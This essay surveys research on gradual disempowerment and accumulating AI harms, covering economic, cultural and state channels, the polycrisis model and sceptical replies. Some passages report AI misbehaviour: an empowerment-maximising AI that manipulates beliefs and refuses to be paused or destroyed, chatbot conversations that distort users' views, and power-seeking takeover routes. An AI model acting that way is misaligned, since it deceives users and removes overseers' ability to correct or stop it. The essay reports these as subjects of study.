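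David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He thinks Western states have treated their people well for the past two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) describes the same worry in Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse*, that states and companies won't care about people they don't need. Duvenaud's historical claim is broad, and oil-funded states are the obvious place to test it.

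### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up nearly 70 percent of GDP, and around 60 percent of income goes to labour. Companies therefore earn most of their money, directly or indirectly, by making things people will pay for, and they have to pay workers to help make them. This arrangement doesn't depend on kindness, though it works badly for people with little money.

AI weakens both ties by giving companies a substitute for workers. A company can copy a good AI system as soon as it has the computers to run it, but a surgeon takes many years to train. Duvenaud expects that once machines operate more safely than surgeons, hospitals that still use human surgeons will look reckless. He also expects investors to see less point in paying for universities, which would leave people even less able to compete. He compares future workers to twelve-year-olds, whom employers wouldn't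 want even at a dollar an hour and may not legally hire.

Many of these decisions would be good individually. Collins has argued for giving more decisions to AI because research since the 1950s has shown that statistical prediction can outperform human judgement in some fields. But he also thinks competition could push this process until people have no part in it.

The 80,000 Hours profile describes how this might feel inside a company. People at the first firms to adopt AI don't feel disempowered, because their firms are winning, and rivals copy them. Later, a board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the systems had a much better strategy. The directors still have the authority to change course, but they can't use it without badly damaging the company.

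Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. People are relatively disempowered when their share of influence shrinks, even if they are getting richer. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while household spending falls from 70 percent of it to 14 percent. Households would spend twice as much, but companies would get 86 percent of their business from elsewhere, largely from other automated companies buying chips, energy and machinery. Companies would then have little reason to consult households about the economy's purpose.

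People are absolutely disempowered when they can no longer get what they need. If households' income doubled but competition for land and energy tripled the price of food and housing, they could buy only two-thirds as much of both. Duvenaud expects such scarcity to return only after a long and comfortable period in which the machine economy doubles in size many times. A family could then lose its land without any theft, because its bill under an ordinary property tax would rise with the land's value to the machine economy until the family had to sell.

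People might avoid this by owning the AI systems and living off the profits. Duvenaud thinks setting up such protections is a great idea, but that they are more fragile than they look. He points out that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Similarly, small savers in 2025 couldn't buy shares directly in several leading AI companies because the companies were still private. He admits that he can't say conclusively how owners would lose their income, and that people might keep collecting a small rent forever.

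### Culture

AI could weaken the long-standing check on customs that harm the people who follow them, and it could also take over much of what people do in culture. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes three ways this takeover might happen. AI systems make stories, music and analysis more cheaply than people can, so human artists lose their audience and income. Recommendation algorithms decide which works reach whom. Chatbots replace the friends, mentors and opponents with whom people work out what they believe. *Memetic Capture* presents this last change as the most profound because it cuts the link between culture and human experience.

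The market already rewards some culture that few people would defend. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret watching it and producers know it is low quality, but a producer who switches to long educational videos loses views. Giving everyone a loyal AI adviser wouldn't change this incentive, because the producer's adviser would correctly report that clickbait brings in more money.

Relative disempowerment in culture might be quite pleasant. People would still enjoy films and argue about politics, but AI systems would produce most new ideas and determine which of them spread. Under absolute disempowerment, people could no longer find out what was happening to them or agree that it was wrong.

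*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which Douglas and Duvenaud co-wrote, provides some large-scale evidence about the early stages. The study used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could lead people to believe false things, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality was the most common of the severe problems, and it appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in personal matters such as relationships. Some users asked for the exact words to send a romantic partner and came straight back for the next message. Some later regretted what they had sent, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

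Even at a rate below one in a thousand, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day could have tens of thousands of these cases daily. More importantly, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so a company that trains its models on such ratings may unintentionally make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores answers during training. Although it had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering one.

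Among conversations that users left feedback on, the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

The study concerns individuals, and bad relationship advice is very different from humanity losing control of its culture, but the researchers suggest a possible link. Before people have to compete with fully independent AI systems, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. If people using AI do better work than people working alone, but that work reflects their values less faithfully, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from human values even while people still hold every job.

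### The state

A government depends on people to pay taxes, run its offices and fight its wars. These people can evade taxes, resign, leak documents or disobey orders, and to avoid this, a government has to keep enough of them reasonably content. Voting gives people more precise control, at least where governments respect the results.

Governments have much the same reasons as companies to adopt AI, such as lower costs and faster decisions, and they also fear falling behind rival states. Duvenaud adds a less obvious reason. People without jobs would have a lot of free time, and if their whole income came from the state, they could get ahead only by campaigning for bigger payments. Politics would become a permanent contest over who gets what, and a government that found this unmanageable might start shutting citizens out of politics.

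A relatively disempowered public might have excellent hospitals and honest police, but its elections would change little because ministers wouldn't understand the systems running these services well enough to alter them successfully. Under absolute disempowerment, the government would neglect or mistreat its citizens, and they would be unable to stop it.

Welfare offices provide some evidence, though it is mixed. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) found that state and county systems drifted over time in their purpose, in how people could appeal, and in how their rules were codified. Changes tended to be harder to undo than to make, so the study compares the process to a ratchet.

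But two other features stayed stable in established systems, the point at which a human oversees the decision and who bears the consequences of mistakes. Where these were settled, they blocked the drift. The study concludes that the ratchet isn't inherent to welfare AI. This suggests that the benefits office could automate a great deal and still keep a caseworker with the power to reverse a decision. In the long run, however, Kulveit's argument implies that pressure to remove that caseworker will grow.

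### Why obedient AI doesn't prevent it

Everything described so far could happen with AI systems that only do what their competing owners ask. Mowshowitz stresses that the systems needn't be misaligned, misunderstand their instructions, revolt or collude.

An assistant that helps one person can reduce another person's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) considers a bystander who shares an environment with an assistant and its user, and measures the bystander's empowerment by how much their actions affect what happens next. Suppose the two people share a workshop, and the assistant takes the only key so that it can fetch tools for its user more quickly. The bystander can no longer get in on their own, only when the assistant happens to open the door. A measure based only on whether the room is still accessible would not detect this loss.

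Good AI advice could help people see such problems coming, and Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. He has two reservations. People can all see a bad outcome approaching and still fail to coordinate, as when companies become more bureaucratic every year while everyone complains. Powerful people also may not let everyone have a fully loyal AI adviser. Most people accept that AI shouldn't help with bomb-making, but a government might also stop it from helping to organise an effective protest. Officials could end up with systems that do whatever they ask, while the public gets a restricted version.

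### Fixing one system puts more weight on another

One objection is that people can use one system to repair another, as they often do. Voters have used the state to limit pollution and working hours, newspapers have exposed corrupt ministers, and businesses have lobbied against foolish laws.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that the systems influence one another, but argue that this influence doesn't inherently favor or oppose human values. A law can restrain a company, but the company can also spend money to get the law changed. Such influence has often helped people because they held much of the power in each system. If AI companies came to hold most of the economic power, their lobbying and advertising would shift law and public opinion toward their interests, and friendlier laws would then increase their economic power.

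The second part of the argument is that a repair shifts the burden instead of removing it. Suppose AI has taken most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay every adult $30,000 a year. This solves the immediate economic problem, since people can eat, pay rent and still influence companies as customers.

Living on government payments instead of wages changes people's relationship with the government. When people lived on wages, the government taxed their income, so making them poorer would have reduced its revenue. Now the government pays them. If a region with a million adults keeps voting for the opposition, the government can cut the region's payments by a third and save 10 billion dollars a year without losing any revenue. The companies whose taxes fund the payments also gain leverage over the government, because it can't make the payments without them.

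People now have to control the state almost entirely by political means, just when it has become more powerful and less dependent on them. They could try to protect themselves with a strong constitution and a habit of defending it. But that protection depends on culture, because people must recognise an abuse and agree to resist it. AI systems may be supplying much of the news and conversation through which they would do so.

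This means that a remedy that looks adequate for the economy may be inadequate once its effects on the state and culture are included, and that separate remedies can all rely on the same weak point. It doesn't make redistribution a mistake, since people with neither wages nor payments would be even worse off. Some repairs may still work. For example, a government would have much less leverage from a payment that it couldn't legally vary by region.

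*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that governments may not notice people's economic role shrinking. In its scenario, set around 2049, officials rush emergency relief to industries that visibly collapse, while nobody attends to this slower decline. The paper describes this mechanism without testing it, but it resembles the familiar way councils mend burst pipes and postpone replacing old ones.

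### Measurements and remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy. The first is to measure how much influence people still have. In the economy, researchers could track how much income goes to human workers and how much to AI, and how many major corporate decisions AI makes. In culture, they could estimate how much widely consumed material comes from AI. In politics, they could track AI's role in drafting laws, and treat growing legal complexity as a sign that people can't manage without AI.

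Each of these indicators could mislead. Human workers' share of income might fall while people did well as owners, and laws were already getting longer before AI. Still, governments currently have little information to judge by. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) reviewed AI governance frameworks and found that none sets a level of job displacement that would count as a violation or requires monitoring of indicators such as real wages. The frameworks all call for human oversight or something similar, but none includes a number an auditor could use to check it.

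A measure of human power that is useful to an inspector may be risky for an AI system to maximise. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) explores an AI whose goal is to increase such a measure and share power fairly. Many of the resulting incentives look desirable, but the system might also manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it, presumably because it can't empower anyone while switched off.

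The second kind of remedy limits AI's influence directly. Governments could require human oversight of key decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue progressively. People could also adopt norms against overly autonomous systems. The third kind strengthens people's influence through faster and more representative democracy, AI systems whose work people can understand, better forecasting, and AI delegates that represent individuals. The fourth is basic research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human values.

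Another paper, *Position* (2026), proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. It urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The timing makes sense, but the tax would raise money without making people needed again, so it would protect them only if a later government kept paying after that incentive had gone.

Mowshowitz supports trying many of these measures but expects them to fall short. Human overseers will achieve little if they can't understand a decision and know they may lose their jobs for delaying it. If an AI system can't legally own property, it could find a person to hold property for it. Norms bind only people, and only where others can see and punish violations. He also asks what anyone would do if measurement revealed a problem.

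Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions won't be sufficient. They also think nobody has yet given a compelling picture of a society in which very capable AI is everywhere and people still have meaningful influence. Without some idea of the society they are aiming for, policymakers can't easily judge whether a tax or an oversight rule is helping.

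### How likely and how permanent

80,000 Hours takes the problem seriously but is very uncertain about how likely it is. Its profile lists several reasons to give the problem less priority: advanced AI might help people solve it, AI systems that aren't scheming might never cause an existential catastrophe, there may be no good solutions, and the outcome might not be so bad. It recommends more research above all, which is reasonable because nobody has been able to test the main causal claim. Duvenaud is much more pessimistic. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 percent. That figure is his own judgement and doesn't follow from any calculation in the paper.

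Some people might also remain in charge. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, warned that a small elite could gain control of the world's political and economic decisions through gradual changes as well as deliberate power grabs. Most people would be disempowered in either case, but the elite could reverse the process and would have a reason not to. Hadshar's proposals include giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems so that the branches can still check one another.

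*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats people's loss of meaningful influence as an existential catastrophe only if they also permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. People constantly delegate decisions without giving up the ability to take back control. Shareholders, for example, leave a company to its managers for years at a time but can still dismiss those managers. A survey that found AI made most decisions would therefore show dependence, but researchers would still need to find out whether anyone could change the AI systems' goals or replace the systems.

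Duvenaud thinks the outcome depends on whether global coordination improves before people lose too much influence. People have a lot of influence today but are bad at coordinating on a global scale. AI may make coordination much easier, for example by enforcing agreements that rival countries couldn't otherwise trust, but people's influence may be shrinking at the same time. People can use better coordination to secure their position if it comes early enough, but otherwise the machines may do the coordinating.

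He doesn't expect the decline to stay gradual. As armies automate and people lose touch with the workings of the state, a small group can take over more easily. A general who wants to seize power today has to persuade many soldiers, and a citizen who hears a false announcement on the radio can phone a soldier to check. With a robot army, the plotters would need only the few people who hold its access codes.

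## Harms that pile up until a shock

Institutions could also fail because many ordinary harms interact, even without a plot or an armed takeover, and even if AI never replaced most of the people who work in them. AI already contributes to harms such as fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs. A healthy society can usually cope with any one of these, but some researchers worry about their combined effect.

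### AI as a risk factor

An early form of this argument treats AI as something that makes other dangers worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) borrows Ord's idea of a risk factor, a condition that may not threaten humanity's future directly but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity might well survive the war itself, but it would give the countries involved reasons to use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

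Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the AI of 2022 and the years soon after could be a risk factor of this kind, even if nobody ever built human-level general AI. An AI arms race could tempt developers to neglect safety precautions. It could also raise tension between nuclear powers, making a first strike more likely. Algorithms that promote false claims about vaccines could make people less willing to follow health advice in the next pandemic, and AI might help someone design the pathogen. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power permanently.

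Other effects weaken the institutions meant to deal with these dangers. If social media algorithms polarise voters, elected representatives may become less willing to compromise, which would make it harder to pass laws on pandemics, climate change or anything else. Companies can also gain leverage over governments. In 2021, Australia proposed a law that would make Facebook and Google pay for news. Before the two sides reached an agreement, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

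The paper maps these connections in a diagram. Tension between states affects five of its six sources of existential risk, while the changing relationship between states and their citizens affects only one, permanent repression. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that tension between states may therefore deserve more research, but they call such comparisons speculative because the diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is. That caution seems right, since one strong connection could matter more than five weak ones. They also say little about how AI could reduce these risks, so their analysis doesn't establish whether AI makes the world more dangerous overall.

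### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

In the risk-factor account, AI mostly makes it more likely that something else, such as a nuclear war, will cause the catastrophe. AI has a larger role in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. It would cause a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience, much as individually minor emissions add up to change the climate. A triggering event would then cause a collapse from which society couldn't recover.

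Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis to break the process into four steps:

1. **Disturbance.** Something fairly small goes wrong, such as a fault in one AI model.
2. **Spread.** The effects reach connected systems, as when one trading error sets off automated responses across a market.
3. **Amplification.** The effects grow as they travel. One AI system may build on another's mistakes, or a failed power station may overload its neighbours.
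4. **Transition.** Past a threshold, the whole system changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

People's reactions can also amplify harms. Suppose a government increases surveillance and citizens resist. The government may respond with even more surveillance, and each round further weakens democratic institutions.

These steps could equally describe a bank run or a dying lake, so they don't show that harms from AI will follow the same course. Kasirzadeh illustrates how AI harms might do so with an imagined future called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

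### An imagined collapse in 2040

In this scenario, AI assistants help run homes, cities and companies by 2040, and even mirrors and refrigerators are online. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Both democracies and autocracies monitor their citizens, who censor themselves in response.

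Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, each with its own technology and financial system.

In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts stop essential services, and already unstable financial markets collapse. People protest and riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Small faults in AI systems become serious under the new conditions and spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

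The scenario is useful because it connects harms that different officials usually handle. Poor digital security lets the attack through, the fragile economy spreads the damage, and distrust hinders repairs. An official responsible for only one of these problems might reasonably conclude that it posed no threat to civilisation.

But the trigger is too large to show much about the erosion that came before it. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could be enough once society has become fragile, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A better illustration would use a shock that the world has already survived, such as the 2003 blackouts in North America and Europe, and explain why the society of 2040 couldn't survive the same thing.

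It is also strange that unemployment and surveillance grow for over a decade in Kasirzadeh's scenario without any successful political reaction. *Why do we need social singularity?* makes the same criticism of both this scenario and gradual disempowerment, arguing that they include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would limit it.

### How it differs from a sudden takeover

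Kasirzadeh identifies three differences between this path and a sudden takeover. They concern where the trouble starts, how it spreads and how it develops.

A takeover starts with one superintelligent system that can reach almost everything, because it can use computing power, factories and energy grids. Harms accumulate when many AI systems each cause local trouble, which spreads through particular connections, for example from trading software to banks and then to the businesses that borrow from them.

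A takeover also accelerates in one direction, because each resource the system gains helps it acquire the next and nothing limits it the way a shortage of prey limits predators. An accumulating crisis develops more slowly and allows partial recoveries, which an observer could easily mistake for full ones, but society gradually becomes less able to correct itself.

The two paths require different precautions. To prevent a takeover, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulating harms, Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

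Limits on the most advanced AI might do little to prevent harms that accumulate. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that these harms come from using AI widely in connected institutions without suitable safeguards. The harms could therefore continue even if AI systems stopped becoming more capable.

### Would the collapse be permanent?

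Kasirzadeh answers two objections. One is that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any past civilisation, and gives the example of Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

This reply supports the claim that a collapse could spread worldwide, but doesn't show that it would be permanent. Covid-19 is an awkward example, because it reached almost every country and societies recovered. Connections can also speed up recovery. After a regional blackout, for example, neighbouring grids can supply power and engineers from elsewhere can help with repairs.

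A worldwide collapse would leave no undamaged region to help the others, which is a good reason to expect a slower and more painful recovery than after a regional one. But recovery would be impossible only if the collapse destroyed something survivors needed to rebuild and couldn't replace, such as knowledge or resources. Kasirzadeh doesn't show that it would, and at the end of the 2040 scenario irreversible collapse is a serious possibility but hasn't happened.

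Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulating harms lead to a catastrophe that needn't be existential. The historical objection has much less force against this version. A collapse that lasted for decades and killed millions of people would be a global catastrophe even if later generations rebuilt everything.

The other objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage, because it reflects how societies work and could help researchers design better monitoring. The monitoring would track combined effects and warn when society was approaching a threshold, but researchers would have to know roughly where the threshold was. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that they still need models of how the feedback changes over time, and better ways to tell when disruptions have become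 critical.

### Why people might not notice

Even good monitors may have trouble seeing these harms. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) illustrates the problem with a single hypothetical user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who checked the answers one at a time would find nothing wrong. But over many sessions, the chatbot learns which explanations the user accepts, and the user finds it harder to consider any others.

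Li and colleagues give three reasons why people miss such harms. No dramatic event attracts attention. The cause is hard to identify, since a person who becomes more isolated while using a chatbot may be using it because they were already isolated. And researchers have to decide which outcome to measure, over what period and against what baseline. Averages can also be misleading. One study of teenagers found that social media use was associated with better moods for some, worse moods for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

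Li and colleagues argue that a safety test can't find a harm it isn't designed to detect. This makes it risky to infer from a small number of reported incidents that little harm is building up. They don't claim that these accumulating harms are as severe as existential threats, or that repeated use of AI is generally harmful.

The decline of institutions can stay hidden in a similar way, and Vredenburgh's main example is financial crises. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble didn't lead to stricter rules. The system kept absorbing shocks until reserves fell too low, and then it became vulnerable all at once. If AI weakens institutions in this way, there may be no medium-sized failure of the kind Christiano thought might frighten people into acting. Since the financial crisis, central banks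 have used stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with sudden losses. Vredenburgh thinks researchers need similar ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI.

Caution about individual decisions might not help much either. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. A regulator applying it to one hospital's new scheduling software would approve the software, because the extra risk to society is tiny and the benefits are large, and would approve the next thousand systems for the same reason. A regulator who considered all thousand together might refuse, but Vredenburgh notes that the principle doesn't specify whether to assess them individually or together.

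### Bales's polycrisis model

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how interactions between harms might work in more detail. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales makes three assumptions about the next few decades:

- Many people and institutions continue to share power, and no single actor can ignore the united opposition of the rest.
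- AI speeds up social change, but people can still follow what is happening, at least with the help of AI tools.
- AI agents become common, but none is insatiable, like the imaginary machine that conquers the world to make more paperclips.

These assumptions rule out the standard story of a sudden takeover, at least at the beginning. They describe only the starting point, and Bales allows the crisis itself to overturn them later. The model then makes three claims:

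- **HARMS.** AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
- **INTERACTION.** The harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would have caused alone.
- **CATASTROPHE.** The combined harm will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

HARMS is the easiest to accept. Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages and the concentration of wealth and power. The argument requires several of these to occur, but not all. When Bales finished the paper in February 2025, language models' hacking abilities were still rudimentary. AI agents broke into real companies' systems the following year, so this part of the case is now stronger.

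INTERACTION depends mainly on the idea that some harms make a society worse at dealing with all the others. Bales suggests four ways this could happen. Rising inequality could leave some people frustrated and wanting to replace the existing elite, with support from those who feel left out, and the resulting conflict would weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience, as Covid-19 did in Britain, where hospitals had little spare capacity at the worst moments. Wealthy people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and then have less reason to fix public problems. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problems are.

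However, one harm can reduce another. Bales gives the example of a dramatic AI accident that leads to careful regulation, which prevents other harms. To understand how events could go badly wrong, Bales concentrates on the interactions that make things worse, so the model can't be used to judge which kind of interaction would be more common.

### From polycrisis to catastrophe

Bales describes three routes to an existential catastrophe. In the first, a few people, companies or countries gain most of the benefits of AI and use surveillance and automated armies to stay in charge. Disinformation and weakened institutions make it harder for anyone to stop them. If their rule lasted long enough, humanity might permanently lose the chance of a much better future.

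Another route is systemic control loss, in which AI systems end up making most important decisions, much as in gradual disempowerment. Bales adds that systems serving rival groups might compete in ways that make nearly everyone worse off. A polycrisis would make this route more likely, because a weakened society would find it harder to identify the problem and take back control of those decisions.

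The last route is a takeover by AI systems that seek power. Bales argues that a society in crisis would be easier to overthrow, in reply to common doubts that AI will be capable enough to seize control or seek power strongly enough to take the risk. If AI systems already made most of the decisions, a takeover would require less capability and attempting one would be less risky for them. The public would also be less able to notice the danger and agree on a response.

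These routes seem to need governments to be both weak and strong, because interacting harms weaken the state, yet a lasting dictatorship needs a state that can watch and control everyone. Bales suggests that some states could weaken while others grew stronger, or that a weak state could fall to a coup whose leaders then built a strong one. Both are possible, but they add steps to an already long argument.

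Bales argues that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible, not that it is probable. The paper compares this to NASA's space mission planning, in which engineers study any failure plausible enough to be worth preventing, without having to prove that it will happen. Three claims can each be plausible and still be unlikely to all be true. Bales gives no probabilities, but suppose for illustration that HARMS has a 50 percent chance of being true, INTERACTION has a 40 percent chance if HARMS is true, and CATASTROPHE has a 10 percent chance if both are. The chance of all three is then 2 percent. Even a 2 percent chance of an existential catastrophe would justify a lot of research.

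### Safeguards that fail together

A simple calculation shows why interaction matters so much. Suppose a country has three safeguards against a cyberattack on its power grid. Security staff can block the attack, engineers can restart the grid, and households can manage without power until the engineers succeed. Each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in

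0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent of attacks, which is one in 1,000.

Now suppose that an attack that gets past the security staff also damages the control rooms, so the chance that the engineers fail rises to 30 percent. If they do fail, the blackout drags on, rumours spread and people start hoarding food, which raises the chance that households can't cope to 60 percent. All three safeguards then fail in

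0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.018

or 1.8 percent of attacks, which is about one in 56. The country is 18 times more likely to suffer a complete failure. An inspector who tested each safeguard separately on an ordinary day would still find that each failed 10 percent of the time.

For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence for policymakers, suggests layers of defence that are independent as well as overlapping. Layers that all ran the same software wouldn't be independent. Grossi (2025) makes a related criticism of simple layered models of AI risk in *What are the odds?*, arguing that when we have no basis for preferring one estimate to another, the relationships between the layers make disaster more likely than it first appears.

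AI could also weaken every safeguard a little without making one failure cause the next. If tired staff and public distrust doubled each failure rate to 20 percent, and the failures remained independent, all three safeguards would fail in 0.8 percent of attacks, eight times as often as before. *Defence in depth against human extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) uses prevention, response and resilience as its three layers. It describes risk factors as conditions that can weaken these layers without immediately threatening extinction. The effects that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe could matter in this way even if each was quite small.

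But interaction can also make people safer. Suppose a successful attack puts everyone on alert, and the chances that the engineers and the households fail each drop to 5 percent. All three safeguards then fail in only 0.025 percent of attacks, a quarter of the rate for independent failures. All these numbers are invented. The case for an accumulative catastrophe depends heavily on whether real harms from AI would mostly weaken the remaining safeguards or strengthen them, which the research described here doesn't measure.

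### Institutions that break and institutions that run without people

Researchers sometimes treat accumulating harms and gradual disempowerment as the same risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both under "gradual loss of control", which it defines as small disruptions that weaken resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But its worked example is an economy in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford to live. That economy might never suffer a critical event, and could keep growing while people lost their role in it.

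In Kasirzadeh's scenario, institutions break down, with power outages, market crashes and unrest that governments can't control. Under gradual disempowerment, the power supply might be more reliable than ever and institutions might answer every letter within a minute, but nobody outside them could change what they did. A survey of outages, riots and public trust might detect the breakdown early but miss this loss of influence completely.

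The two outcomes also have opposite effects on AI. A long worldwide blackout would shut down data centres, so AI systems would lose much of their influence. Gradual disempowerment can last only if AI systems keep running. One outcome could still lead to the other, for example if a government that had barely survived a crisis handed its remaining work to AI to restore order.

Some protections against a breakdown would therefore do nothing about disempowerment, or would make it worse. The benefits office could buy a second AI system from a different supplier so that payments would continue if the first one crashed. But claimants would have no more say than before, and managers would have even less reason to employ caseworkers. Keeping enough caseworkers to handle claims by hand would better protect the office against both problems.

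## The case that institutions will hold

In all these scenarios, voters, judges, shareholders and managers see at least some of what is happening and still fail to stop it. Many people doubt they would fail, including some who are very worried about AI.

### Missing steps

One complaint is that the scenarios are vague. They describe pressures, such as competition and growing complexity, and an ending in which people have lost control, but they don't clearly explain how one leads to the other or which factors matter most. Someone could accept that all these pressures exist and still expect things to go well. AI might run complicated systems better than people do and help people coordinate, and inequality could grow without humanity as a whole losing control. If the outcome depends on a particular factor, such as how wise the advice from widely used AI systems is, researchers should be able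 to test for it.

The argument about the economy, for example, is missing a step. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a long sceptical essay, accepts that people may stop earning wages. But if AI systems don't earn wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition doesn't obviously change this, because an owner can let AI systems run a business unsupervised and still collect the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, copying them would be cheap, so their pay might fall to roughly the cost of the computers they run on, and governments could tax the rest. People would still own the wealth, but it would probably be concentrated among very few of them, which the essay considers a real danger.

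It is similarly unclear what would stop a candidate from winning an election by promising to feed people who were going hungry while the machine economy boomed. Kulveit and colleagues answer that trouble in one system spreads to the others. In the comments on the sceptical essay, its author asks why, if the economy, culture and the state all serve people fairly well now, they wouldn't instead help to keep one another working well.

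Other critics doubt that institutions serve people well now. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002, and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. The share of American adults in the lowest band of literacy also rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023, mostly before AI could have had much effect. If institutions and the public's ability to correct them were already in decline, anyone whose model starts with healthy institutions will expect trouble too late and recommend remedies that people can't use.

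This makes the future look worse, but it is also a problem for the gradual account. Employers and the government needed American workers throughout the period that Gilens and Page studied, so being needed doesn't seem to have given those workers much say over policy. Perhaps it only prevents extremely bad outcomes. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. But even that protection is weak, since the Soviet and Chinese governments needed their peasants and their policies still caused famines that killed millions.

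We can expect a chess master to beat a beginner without knowing which moves will decide the game, because people have watched this happen many times. Nobody has watched a modern society stop needing its people, so the chess analogy is a weak defence of vague accounts of how AI would erode institutions.

A better reply is to supply the steps, and the sceptical essay itself makes the most detailed attempt. Its scenario has about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Their AI systems don't seek power, but they serve people imperfectly and spend some resources on aims that no human values. People who hand over more control to AI get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that AI deserves its share or that nobody should worry about what happens in 20 years. AI products that warn about the trend sell badly because customers take the warnings as insults,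 so companies stop offering them. A minority sees the problem but has too few votes and too little money to fix it. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that keep for their own purposes more than 99 percent of the value they create.

The essay's author found this more convincing than expected, but still thought such a large cultural change unlikely. Big cultural changes have often happened because an older generation died, and people in this future may live much longer. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that old people usually lose influence well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch with the people in charge, and that nearly everyone could lose influence to AI in the same way.

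So the story can have definite steps. But the version above depends on AI systems that take resources for themselves, and many sceptics would say this is simply misaligned AI.

### The helpful adviser

Suppose developers solve alignment, meaning that an AI system reliably does what its user wants. A minister planning to automate a department could then ask the system whether the change would leave ministers without any power, and get an honest answer. A shareholder could ask the same about a company's new rules. If the answer was yes, they would choose something else. Wanting to keep their own power would be reason enough, even if they didn't care about humanity. On this view, people could all lose control only if their AI advisers deceived them or served them badly, which would be ordinary misalignment.

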